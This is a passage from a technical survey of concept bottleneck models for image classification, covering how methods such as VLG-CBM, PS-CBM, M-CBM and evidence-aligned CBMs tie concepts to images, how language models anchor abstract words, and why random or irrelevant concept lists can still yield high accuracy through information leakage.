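The striped chest shows that a rule about which concepts can be listed doesn't guarantee that people can check a score. The phrase passes any test of visibility, but the chest is out of view in this photograph. A detector trained on CUB's species-level labels may still give the concept a high score, and the bird may in fact have a striped chest. An expert would make the same inference from the bird's back, which supports using context. But she would know that she was inferring it, and the score doesn't distinguish an inference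 from an observation. A model that could output "not visible" would help more here than a stricter list.

The argument for visibility is strongest for a concept like "loud music". A score computed from a photograph can depend only on the photograph, so a detector for "loud music" must be responding to something visible, and a reader can't tell from the name what that is. At a silent disco, where the dancers listen through headphones, the detector would probably give a high score even though the room is quiet. A defender of abstract concepts can fairly say that music is part of what makes a place a nightclub, but "loudspeakers" and "a dancing crowd" would carry much of the same information and let a reader see that mistake.

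Whether a snake is venomous may be the most important thing for a hiker to know about it, which is a reason to display "venomous" but not to put it in the bottleneck. The program can look it up after the model names the species and show it next to the answer. The hiker then gets the warning without mistaking it for one of the reasons for the classification.

The blackjack total comes from a user study by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, in which a model scored the sum of the player's cards as a concept. The total is abstract in the sense that no single card shows it, and an object detector might have nothing to draw a box around. Yet a player can check it in a few seconds by adding up the cards. An ace can count as 1 or 11, but the rules of the game cover this, and the model has a separate concept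 for an ace worth 11. Requiring that people can check a concept therefore allows more concepts than requiring that a detector can box it.

### How language models anchor abstract words

If abstract concepts are acceptable when people agree on their visible cues, it matters whether language models propose the cues that people would. Psychologists also use the term "grounding" when they discuss a related question, how abstract words get their meaning. According to grounded-cognition theories, a word such as "justice", which names nothing one can point to, gets its meaning from perceptions, feelings and social situations, including much that a camera can't record.

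Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two psychological experiments on this question with 21 language models. In the first, they gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Each example illustrates one of the four categories the researchers used to sort the answers. "Hug" is something one can sense, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state, and "sun" is a verbal association, related to sympathy without describing it.

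For each noun, they calculated the share of answers in each of the four categories. For each category, they then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns, and they averaged the four correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model gave each type of answer, such as sensory or social, for the same nouns as people did, and 0 would mean no relation.

| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
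|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimate for two groups of people) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings. The best of the 21, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of about 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. Overall, the models gave about the same share of sensory answers as people did, but often for different nouns. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. In the second experiment, which used different words and instructions, the best model reached a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

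An AI model sorted the answers, a task that requires some judgement. Two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 69% of it. Using their labels instead of the AI model's changed the correlations by about 0.01 on average, so the choice of sorter doesn't explain the gap. Training on images did not obviously help. In two pairs of similar models, the version that also handles images did slightly worse than the text-only version, although the versions may differ in other ways.

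The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimension. Each model rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly it related each of 751 nouns to colour, sound, emotion and 11 other dimensions. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. So the models can largely identify which words are tied to the senses, but when the models answer freely, they don't use that information as people do.

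These results don't show that machine-written concept lists are bad, because models writing those lists are prompted for features that help to recognise a thing, usually a concrete one such as a scuba diver, and not for whatever comes to mind about an abstract noun. A reader can also understand and check "a diving tank" even if she would not have thought of it herself. The second experiment included 119 concrete words, and on these the models came closer to people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract words, though 0.53 is still well below the correlation of 0.92 between groups of people.

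More human-like lists would not necessarily be easier to check either. Almost a third of people's answers concerned feelings and other internal states, which a photograph can at best suggest. A language model that matched people perfectly would list more of these.

The findings matter more where the label is abstract, as in privacy recognition, because a designer can't assume that people would agree on the cues a language model lists. Keeping only the cues that several models list wouldn't solve this, since models' lists tend to be similar even where they differ from people's. Language models also give too many verbal associations, which may explain some of the stranger items on older lists. For example, the claim that Anna's hummingbird is named after Anna Mary Robertson looks like an association with the word "Anna".

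The rating experiment suggests a possible remedy: a designer could have a language model write the list and then rate, one phrase at a time, how strongly each relates to sight. The experiment used single nouns, so someone would have to test this on phrases such as "a loud, harsh cry". The ratings could help remove sounds and facts about the class, but they wouldn't show whether the bird in a given photograph is facing the camera.

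## Methods for tying concepts to images

Rating how strongly phrases relate to sight uses only the words. Tying a concept to photographs requires the photographs themselves, which methods use at different stages. Some check a written list against the training images. Others write the list from the images, or find recurring visual patterns and then name them. A few train the finished model to show where in the photograph its evidence lies. None of these approaches secures all four kinds of grounding.

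### Searching photographs for the items on a list

VLG-CBM, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, checks a written list with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts phrases as search terms. Given a photograph and a set of phrases, Grounding DINO draws boxes and gives each box a matching phrase and a confidence. The method builds a classifier in six steps:

1. A language model writes candidate concepts for each class.
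2. Grounding DINO searches each training photograph for the candidates that belong to the photograph's own class.
3. The method throws away boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less.
4. It deletes every concept that has no remaining box in any photograph.
5. It labels each photograph 1 for every concept with a remaining box and 0 for all other concepts on the list.
6. A linear concept detector learns these labels from the features of an existing image network, and a sparse label predictor then learns the classes from the detector's scores.

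While training the concept detector, the method also crops some photographs to a single box and labels the crop with that box's concept alone.

Suppose the candidate concepts for a crow are "black wings", "a thick beak" and "a loud, harsh cry", and the best boxes in one photograph have confidences of 0.41, 0.22 and 0.09. Because the cut-off is 0.15, the photograph gets the labels 1, 1 and 0. But the cry stays on the list if a single box for it passes 0.15 in any other crow photograph, perhaps around an open beak. This rule may explain how "loud, rasping voice" survived the filter. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that "distinctive song" also survived, and was among the five concepts that contributed most to VLG-CBM's classification of one bird.

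Searching each photograph only for its own class's concepts saves a lot of computation, but it changes what the labels mean. Suppose the language model wrote "black wings" for the crow and not for the red-winged blackbird. Every blackbird photograph then gets a 0 for "black wings", even when the bird's wings are black. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, 2026) point out that learning a concept that is positive for only one class is nearly the same as learning the class.

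De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by having Grounding DINO search every photograph for every concept. With the original restriction, VLG-CBM came close to the 76.67% accuracy of a network without concepts while using only one or two concepts per decision, even when random words replaced the real concepts. Without the restriction, it reached 69.12% with about five concepts per decision. The unrestricted labels were also hard to learn. Given one new photograph with a concept and one without it, the resulting detector ranked them correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that the full search would take about 300 days for ImageNet on one graphics processor.

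### How much the detector contributes

With an average of five concepts per class, VLG-CBM classified 75.79% of CUB photographs correctly, against 53.51% for Label-free CBM. This comparison doesn't show how much the object detector contributed, because the two methods also differ in how they train the concept detector and in whether the labels depend on the class. Srivastava and colleagues do not report a version of VLG-CBM without the object detector.

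Their ablations, tests that change one part of a method at a time, vary the detector's settings instead. Changing the confidence cut-off moved accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on CUB and by about 0.6 points on Places365. Accuracy on CUB was 75.73% when training used no crops, 75.83% when it used them 20% of the time, and 72.29% when it used them every time. The method uses a box's position only in the crops, so on this evidence the position contributed about 0.1 points.

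Srivastava and colleagues also compared Grounding DINO's detections with the CUB attribute labels. They measured precision (the share of detections that match the labels) and recall (the share of labelled attributes that the model detects), and averaged both over concepts.

| Confidence cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

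More than a quarter of the detections disagree with the labels. A stricter confidence cut-off lowered recall by 12 points but hardly changed precision, so in this range the detector's confidence is a poor guide to whether a detection is correct. Some of the disagreement must come from CUB's noisy labels. The detector may also respond mainly to the wing and only weakly to whether it is red.

The Waterbirds dataset tests whether models rely on the background by placing birds cut from CUB photographs in front of scenes from Places365. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.70% on CUB to 69.83% on Waterbirds, and VLG-CBM's fell from 75.79% to the same 69.83%. If training on boxes had tied the concept scores to the bird's body, VLG-CBM's accuracy should have fallen clearly less. This probably didn't happen because its concept detector uses the same features as the ordinary network, and these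 summarise the whole image, including the background.

VLG-CBM therefore improves the wording of the concept list and gives the scores a better training target, but it doesn't make a score depend on the right part of the image. The boxes are used only during training, and the finished model outputs a score for each concept without a location. A person can still check most of its reasons by looking at the image, since they mostly name things that are present. Only 0.56% of the top five reasons on CUB were absences such as "NOT dark wingtips", compared with 23.10% for Label-free CBM. However, the method excludes concepts that a detector can't box, such as an arrangement of objects or the mood of a scene.

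### Writing the list with photographs at hand

A language model given only the word "crow" has to rely on what people have written about crows. PS-CBM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, also gives GPT-4o a few example photographs of each class, usually chosen to differ as much as possible. The method keeps a concept if the four photographs in the class that best match it have an average CLIP similarity to it above 0.20. It then merges concepts whose scores rise and fall together across the training images, and assigns the merged concept to every class that had one of the originals. In the CIFAR-10 model, for example, "hooves" belongs to both deer and horses.

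PS-CBM also uses CLIP to produce the concept labels. A photograph gets a 1 for a concept if the concept belongs to the photograph's class and the similarity between the photograph and the concept exceeds 0.20. VLG-CBM also restricts labels to the class's own concepts, but merging concepts makes this restriction looser in PS-CBM.

The similarity cut-off is the grounding step that Zhao and colleagues tested directly. The figures are averages over 11 datasets.

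| CLIP cut-off | Concepts on the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 548 | 76.20% |
| 0.15 | 548 | 76.14% |
| 0.20 | 545 | 78.35% |
| 0.25 | 458 | 72.71% |
| 0.30 | 145 | 57.55% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.20 removed three concepts on average and increased accuracy by 2.2 points. The cut-off also determines which photographs count as showing a concept, so most of that gain probably came from stricter labels rather than a better list of concepts. The useful range is narrow. At 0.30 the filter removed almost three quarters of the concepts, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

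It is less clear how much the example photographs help. PS-CBM's concepts had higher CLIP similarity to their images than four other methods' concepts did, but those methods differ from PS-CBM in many ways, and PS-CBM had already used CLIP to select its concepts. A fair test would give GPT-4o only the class names and keep everything else the same.

### Starting from common words

He and colleagues do without a language model. V2C-CBM starts from the 10,000 most common English words and combines adjectives and nouns into phrases such as "black head", some of them with a relation such as "made of" in front. It removes phrases that contain a class name. The rest of the procedure uses images to decide which phrases to keep:

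1. From 200,000 unlabelled photographs, CLIP picks those that best match each class name.
2. For each of these photographs, and for rotated and cropped copies of it, CLIP finds the five closest phrases.
3. The method keeps the 500 phrases that come up most often for each class.
4. It repeats the count on the class's own training photographs and keeps the top 50.

The procedure relies on non-visual words rarely being among the five closest to any photograph. Frequency is a weak test of whether a phrase is visual, because a single word in the phrase can produce the match. "Common bird" presumably passed because photographs of birds match "bird". The procedure also picks up surroundings. The three most frequent phrases for "ice bear", ImageNet's name for the polar bear, were "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal".

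The main ablations vary the number of images and the vocabulary. Increasing the number of unlabelled photographs from 1,000 to 200,000 raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.0% on CUB and from 73.1% to 78.0% on a dataset of textures, but only from 97.6% to 98.0% on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues also removed every food word from the vocabulary of a classifier for 101 dishes. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.3%, so the food words help, but a model that is still this accurate without them must be using its remaining words for something other than their meaning.

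V2C-CBM improves the wording of concepts and keeps them short, but still scores them by CLIP similarity to the whole image. It also doesn't draw on a language model's information about each class. With one labelled photograph per class, V2C-CBM averaged 57.8% accuracy across ten datasets, against 63.0% for LaBo, whose concepts came from GPT-3. A possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is that if a bird's head is hidden in the few photographs available, the method may never generate the concept "black head". With all the training photographs, V2C-CBM was slightly ahead, at 85.6% to 85.2%.

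### Captions instead of a list

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of scores with ordinary text. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions for each photograph, following a checklist of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. A program replaces class names and broader category names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone.

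The method identifies concepts in its last step. For each correctly classified training photograph, it finds the phrases that most affect the classifier's output by deleting each phrase in turn and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. It then groups phrases with similar meanings and ranks the groups by their total effect.

A caption describes one photograph, so a person can compare it with the picture phrase by phrase, which is easier than checking a list written for the whole class. However, the label predictor is no longer readable, because the text classifier is a large neural network instead of a weighted sum. A reader can see which words went in and how much deleting each phrase changes the result, but not how the network combines the phrases to reach a decision.

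Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free because the classifier never receives the pixels. This rules out hidden information in continuous scores, but not every shortcut. A captioning model that recognises a Savannah sparrow could write "striped chest" because the species has one, even when the chest is out of view. Removing the species name would not prevent this.

Captions also lose visual detail. On 102 kinds of flower, the caption model reached 84.2%, compared with 97.9% for PS-CBM. On CUB, it outperformed PS-CBM, 76.9% to 70.1%. The two use different image models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using text.

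In one experiment, Cagliyan and colleagues changed only the concept list in VLG-CBM, replacing it with the concepts extracted from their captions. With an average of five concepts per class, accuracy rose from 75.79% to 76.25% on CUB, from 65.73% to 66.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.55% to 88.87% on CIFAR-10. The source of the list therefore made little difference to accuracy when the same object detector supplied the labels.

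### Finding patterns before naming them

All the methods so far start with words. The alternative is to look for patterns that an image network already uses and to find words for them later. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a longer or shorter list in which most entries are zero. Let *a* be the features that an image network computes for a photograph. The autoencoder computes hidden values *h* and then tries to rebuild *a* from them:

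h = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + d)

â = W₂h + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, W₂, b and d are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising, on average over the training images,

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ |hⱼ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large hidden values, which pushes most of these values to zero. Each hidden unit then tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a dark stripe through the eye. In the bird model that De Santis and colleagues trained, a photograph activates about 8 of the 512 hidden units on average.

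*Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies this method to CLIP. Each hidden unit of the autoencoder corresponds to a direction in CLIP's vector space, and the unit is named after the word whose text vector lies closest to that direction. The hidden values serve directly as concept scores. He and colleagues note that the autoencoder learns from a large general collection of captioned images, so one set of concepts can serve many datasets. Each new dataset needs only a new linear label predictor.

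### Image segments as concepts

*DCBM* looks for pieces of images instead of hidden units. Its first version, Knab, Prasse and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual and Semantic Interpretability through Visually Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models*, takes 50 training photographs per class and has a segmentation model cut them into pieces. CLIP turns each piece into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into, typically, 2,048 groups. One group from CUB contains birds' legs and another contains birds clinging to a vertical trunk. The centre of each group, *c*, is a concept, and its score for a photograph with vector *u* is

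(u · c) / ‖c‖².

The method names the group after the closest entry in a list of common words or attributes. But the concept itself is a picture, so a person can ignore the name and look at the group's central example.

Knab, Prasse and colleagues tested their grounding step with three segmentation models. Grounding DINO needs the names of parts to search for, and the other two need no prompt. The choice of model made little difference to accuracy, which ranged from 81.3% to 82.4% on CUB and from 77.4% to 77.9% on ImageNet. A linear classifier on the same CLIP features, without concepts, reached 85.7% and 83.9%, so using concepts lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CUB and 6 on ImageNet.

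Every concept began as something visible because it came from an image segment. Its score for a new photograph may still not depend on the matching part, because the formula compares the vector of the whole photograph with the vector of the small segment. Knab, Prasse and colleagues use heatmaps to show where a concept appears, but only after the model has made its prediction.

### Treating a name as a hypothesis

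M-CBM, the method of De Santis and colleagues, starts from a classifier already trained for the task. They argue that a list of concepts written in advance may name things the images don't show. For example, language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions.

A sparse autoencoder first breaks the classifier's features into patterns. On CUB, the patterns that remained after pruning preserved about 98% of the classifier's accuracy. GPT-4.1 then names each pattern using ten photographs that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, half of them chosen to look like the first ten.

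*Discover-then-Name* does nothing further once it has named a hidden unit. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as "only a hypothesis" about what the unit does. They have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 photographs per concept as showing the concept or not, then train a new concept detector on those labels rather than using the unit's own values as scores. GPT-4.1 judges the photographs in grids of 25, each shown next to a second grid of the photographs that activate the unit most. Labelling costs about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model.

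De Santis and colleagues tested the labelling step on CUB by comparing GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for 293 attributes. Given only the attribute's name, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.91% of the time. Adding the grid of examples raised this to 69.46%, and showing the photographs one at a time raised it to 74.00%. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would raise the cost to $9,250. Because the human labels are noisy, the differences between these agreement rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

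De Santis and colleagues then replaced 5 of the 25 example photographs with ones that showed a different attribute. GPT-4.1 wrongly assigned the original attribute to 23.2% of photographs that showed this different attribute, compared with 19.8% of other photographs that lacked the original. The difference could be due to chance. They take this as a sign of robustness, since the bad examples did little harm.

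It also means that the labels depend mainly on the name. If GPT-4.1 misnames a pattern, the new detector learns to detect what the name describes instead of what the original network responded to. M-CBM's scores therefore match the concept names more closely, which helps someone who wants a model she can check. But the finished model may reach its predictions differently from the original classifier, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know how that classifier worked.

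M-CBM's accuracy depends on the model that names and labels the concepts. With GPT-4.1 and about five concepts per decision, it reached 73.70% on CUB and 72.18% on ImageNet. With InternVL3.5, a model with downloadable weights, accuracy fell to 71.40% on CUB and 56.76% on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 wrote vaguer names that often resembled one another, and merging the similar ones shrank the ImageNet list to 1,768 concepts.

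### What naming afterwards costs

When a method discovers its own concepts, the user can't choose the list. Tapli and colleagues describe a hematologist who wants a classifier to use particular features of blood cells. With such a method, the hematologist can't simply add those features, because no hidden unit will represent a feature that the image network never learned. DCBM gives users some control, since they can choose the number of groups, the segmentation model and the vocabulary for names, but they can't specify a particular concept.

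The name may also describe its pattern poorly. De Santis and colleagues compare several models' explanations for one photograph of a great grey shrike, a grey bird with a black mask.

| Method | Strongest reasons | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" | Correct |
| Label-free CBM | "black cap and white 'eyeline'", "a white breast" | Correct |
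| VLG-CBM, every concept searched in every photograph | "NOT red shoulders", "NOT stocky body", "NOT large black spider" | Correct |
| *Discover-then-Name* | "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" | Scissor-tailed flycatcher |

Zhao and colleagues show similar names from *Discover-then-Name* for other birds, including "Worcestershire", "Debian" and "Turkmenistan". Both teams were presenting competing methods, so they may have chosen examples where *Discover-then-Name* did badly. For a wedding photograph, its top reasons began sensibly with "bridal" and "couple".

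Such words get in because the naming rule always picks the closest word, even when none in the vocabulary describes the pattern. A single word also can't express a pattern like "black mask across eyes". A person can see that "Debian", a computer operating system, is wrong for a bird, but she can't tell what the unit responds to. A plausible wrong name would be worse, because she would have no reason to doubt it.

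More careful naming doesn't remove the problem. Some of M-CBM's concepts for ordinary moles refer to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly changed how the skin looked, and that GPT-4.1 wrongly treated the change as a feature.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, reduce the number of names that people have to check. They begin with an ordinary classifier, which serves as a teacher, and a large set of unnamed patterns from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they find the images on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst, and look for parts of those images that the teacher uses and the current concepts miss. They then add whichever pattern active in those parts best accounts for the remaining difference from the teacher's output. Naming starts only after the selection is complete, when there are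 often a few dozen concepts to name.

With so few concepts, slower naming methods become practical. An AI system can make edits to an image, such as changing an object's colour but not its shape, and see which ones affect the concept's score. Choosing the closest word in CLIP's space does not test a name against such counterexamples. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, partly because a well-named concept may reflect an accidental correlation in the data.

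### Showing the evidence

Even a good concept name and an accurate score don't show what in the photograph produced the score. Some methods build that evidence into the model.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes a model that uses learned example images, called prototypes, to assign concepts to a photograph. A segmentation model first divides the photograph into a fixed number of parts. For each part, the main model selects a prototype and assigns that prototype's concepts to the part. A table shows each prototype's picture next to its concepts.

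This moves much of the checking from single photographs to the table. Suppose a model for road signs has a prototype whose picture is a red triangle but whose concepts are "red" and "round". A person who reads the table can spot the mistake once and know that every sign matched to that prototype will get the wrong shape. For a particular photograph, she only has to judge whether the part looks like its prototype. The method needs a segmentation model that finds the right parts, which the paper treats as extra work comparable to labelling concepts. It is poorly suited to concepts that no single part shows, such as "crowded".

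*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also uses prototypes, and tests whether they match the right places. At each point that people had marked as a body part on a CUB photograph, the test takes the ten prototypes most similar to the image there. The point counts as a success if any of them belongs to a concept that mentions the part. The success rate was 66% for birds and 84% for cars. The test is lenient, since each point has ten chances to match and "solid yellow wing" counts as a match for a black wing, but a third of the bird points still had no match.

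The Evidence-Aligned CBM of Yan and colleagues goes furthest in tying a score to a region. It divides the photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and computes the evidence for a concept in each cell. The concept's score is the average over all 256 cells:

z = (1/256) · Σ (w · F(p) + b),

where F(p) holds the features of cell *p*, and *w* and *b* are weights that the model learns for that concept. Take an invented photograph with only four cells, where the evidence for "striped chest" is 3.2 on the chest, 0.4 on the beak and −0.8 in each of two background cells. The score is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5, and a reader can see that the chest supplied nearly all the positive evidence. This map is an exact breakdown of the score.

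An exact breakdown can still point to the wrong place, so Yan and colleagues train the maps on masks, outlines that people have drawn around the relevant parts. They add three penalties to the usual training:

- The features inside the mask must match the weights of their own concept better than those of other concepts.
- The evidence must be positive inside the mask and negative outside it, with both areas counting equally however small the part is.
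- Blurring the masked part must lower the score more than blurring another part of similar size in the same photograph.

The blurring penalty is needed because features in one cell can carry information from elsewhere in the image. If the score for "striped chest" came from the beak, blurring the chest would change the score little. The penalty compares this change with the effect of blurring another part, because damage anywhere in an image can change a network's scores.

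Yan and colleagues measured how well each concept's strongest evidence coincided with the annotated part. Across six datasets, their model beat the best of twelve other CBMs by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. Based on their ablations, they attribute the improvement in location to the region penalties. When they kept annotations for only 5% of the training images and used class labels alone for the rest, the model still beat every other method on location, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its classification accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version.

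Of the methods here, this one comes closest to securing all four kinds of grounding, but it relies on the human labelling that machine-written lists were meant to replace. Masking 5% of the images takes far less work than masking all of them, but for CUB's roughly 6,000 training photographs it still means outlining every relevant part in about 300. Two of the datasets that Yan and colleagues used, one of flowers and one of food, have no masks, so the model trains on them without the region penalties. The penalties also can't help with non-visual concepts, because nobody can outline the part of a photograph that shows "loud music".

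## Why irrelevant words can give high accuracy

In many concept bottleneck models with machine-written concepts, someone could replace every concept with a random string and lose little accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't justify keeping "loud music" on a concept list, and it doesn't show that the score for "striped chest" depends on the bird's chest. Researchers still often cite accuracy as evidence that a model's concepts are good. The label predictor receives only concept scores, so it seems that those scores must describe the birds well for the model to name most of them correctly.

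The cause is information leakage, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines two forms of it. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other. Suppose 200 species are equally common and half have a white throat. Knowing whether the throat is white narrows the choice to 100 species, which is one bit of information. If the score for "white throat" narrows it to ten species, the score carries about 4.3 bits, of which about 3.3 are leakage.

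Debole and colleagues estimate leakage by checking whether predicted concepts contain more information about the label than true ones do. A low estimate doesn't always mean that a model uses its concepts. One model in *Measuring What Matters* had almost no leakage because it predicted the label directly from the image.

### Two linear layers make one

In Label-free CBM, a fixed image network turns a photograph into a list of features, *z*. The concept detector is a single linear layer, which multiplies *z* by a matrix *A* to get the concept scores. The label predictor is another linear layer, which multiplies those scores by a matrix *B*. Multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product:

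B(Az) = (BA)z = Wz.

The whole model is therefore one linear classifier, *W*, applied directly to the image features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and say that both Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM have it.

As an invented example, suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best linear classifier for the Savannah sparrow is 3z₁ + z₂. The table gives two concept lists that both produce this classifier.

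| Concepts and their scores | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "striped chest" = z₁ + z₂, "white throat" = z₁ − z₂ | 2 and 1 | 3z₁ + z₂ |
| "jurisprudentes" = z₁, "handle" = z₁ + 2z₂ | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3z₁ + z₂ |

The two models give every photograph the same Savannah score, but one model's explanation refers to the chest and throat, while the other's refers to two words from a text on Roman law. Rescaling the concept scores, as Label-free CBM does, doesn't prevent this, because the label predictor can undo the rescaling by changing its weights and constant.

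Even with the collapse, some concept lists are better than others. With "striped chest" as the only concept, the model could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂, so it couldn't produce 3z₁ + z₂. The names stop affecting accuracy once the list has enough different concepts to rebuild the features.

### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava and colleagues proved how the error shrinks as the list grows. They consider a detector that nobody has trained, whose weights are random numbers from a normal distribution. Let *d* be the number of image features and *k* the number of random concepts. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the features, with weights *w*. A label predictor that sees only the random concepts can imitate its output with an expected squared error of at most

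λmax · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. λmax is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most.

The vector *w* has *d* dimensions, and the random concepts span a *k*-dimensional subspace. The label predictor can exactly reproduce the part of *w* that lies in this subspace, which on average contains k/d of *w*'s squared length. It can't reproduce the rest, and each unit of squared length it misses adds at most λmax to the error.

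The image network that most researchers use for CUB has 512 features. Suppose that λmax is 1 and ‖w‖² is 4, both invented values.

| Random concepts (k) | 1 − k/512 | Largest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 384 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 512 or more | 0 | 0 |

With 512 random concepts, the model can match the direct classifier exactly. With 256, it may still classify almost as well, because the theorem limits the error in a class's score, and a small error often doesn't change which class scores highest. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half as many concepts as features were enough to preserve the accuracy of an ordinary network.

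Machine-written lists are often long enough for this. The ImageNet version of Label-free CBM has more than 4,500 concepts, while its image network has 2,048 features. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to this model, because its detector is trained and its label predictor uses only a few dozen concepts per class. But the length of the list alone is a reason to doubt that the model's accuracy comes from what the phrases mean.

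### Random strings and Roman law

Experiments had shown the effect before anyone proved the theorem. As Srivastava and colleagues recount, An Yan, Wang and colleagues had found in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) that a randomly chosen concept list approaches the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grows. (This is a different team from the one behind the Evidence-Aligned CBM.)

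In the same year, Roth, Kim and colleagues reported a related result for CLIP without a concept bottleneck. Their method, WaffleCLIP, adds random words or characters to the class names, and it worked about as well as adding descriptions written by a language model. A better score with descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model uses their content. The result doesn't show leakage through concepts, because the class name stays in the text.

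Tapli and colleagues tested the collapse directly on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. One list contained 2,500 random strings such as "ukwnyhilecetox". Another contained nouns, verbs and adjectives from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, including "jurisprudentes", "fifth" and "handle". With either list, the linear model classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings made almost no difference to accuracy.

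The words on the list still affect the scores in such a model. The detector learns to predict the similarity a vision-language model computes between "ukwnyhilecetox" and each photograph, which varies between photographs even though the string means nothing. Thousands of such scores give the label predictor plenty of information for predicting the label.

### Putting a bend in the detector

An obvious way to stop the linear layers from collapsing is to make the detector non-linear. Tapli and colleagues build it from two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative values with zero. This made the concept list matter on ImageNet100, where accuracy with random strings was about 25 points lower than with relevant concepts and varied more between training runs.

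The model with relevant concepts reached 85.47%, so the model with random strings still classified roughly 60% of the photographs correctly. A possible reason is that part of the collapse remains, because the detector's second linear layer feeds directly into the linear label predictor and those two layers still act as one. The list now matters because it shapes what the first layer learns. Training that layer to match similarities to random strings does less to make it preserve the information that distinguishes the classes, but it evidently still preserves a good deal of it.

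The non-linearity also lowers accuracy. In its basic form, the non-linear CBM reached 82.27%, compared with 91.30% for a linear classifier on the same image features. To recover some of the difference, Tapli and colleagues also trained the label predictor to imitate the linear classifier, which raised accuracy to 85.47%. They acknowledge that these models still need checking for leakage, since the imitation could bring in information about the label that the concepts don't express.

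### Using fewer concepts per decision

Srivastava and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to limit how many concepts the label predictor may use. They measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (total number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).

Take an invented model with three species and four concepts.

| | Striped chest | Warm eyebrow | White throat | Long tail | Non-zero weights |
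|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Le Conte's sparrow | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House sparrow | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

There are six non-zero weights and three classes, so the NEC is 2. This is an average, and one species here uses three concepts. The NEC is also a poor guide to the length of the concept list. A bird model with an NEC of 5 has 1,000 non-zero weights across its 200 species, and those weights could involve hundreds of different concepts.

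Srivastava and colleagues reach a chosen NEC by starting with a penalty so strong that very few weights remain, relaxing it step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and then removing the smallest weights to match it exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5 because a person can easily look through five concepts. They also expected a small NEC to expose meaningless concepts, since five random mixtures of features hold much less information than 500 do. The table gives the accuracy of an untrained random layer and of two real CBMs, all with an NEC of 5.

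| Image network | Dataset | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
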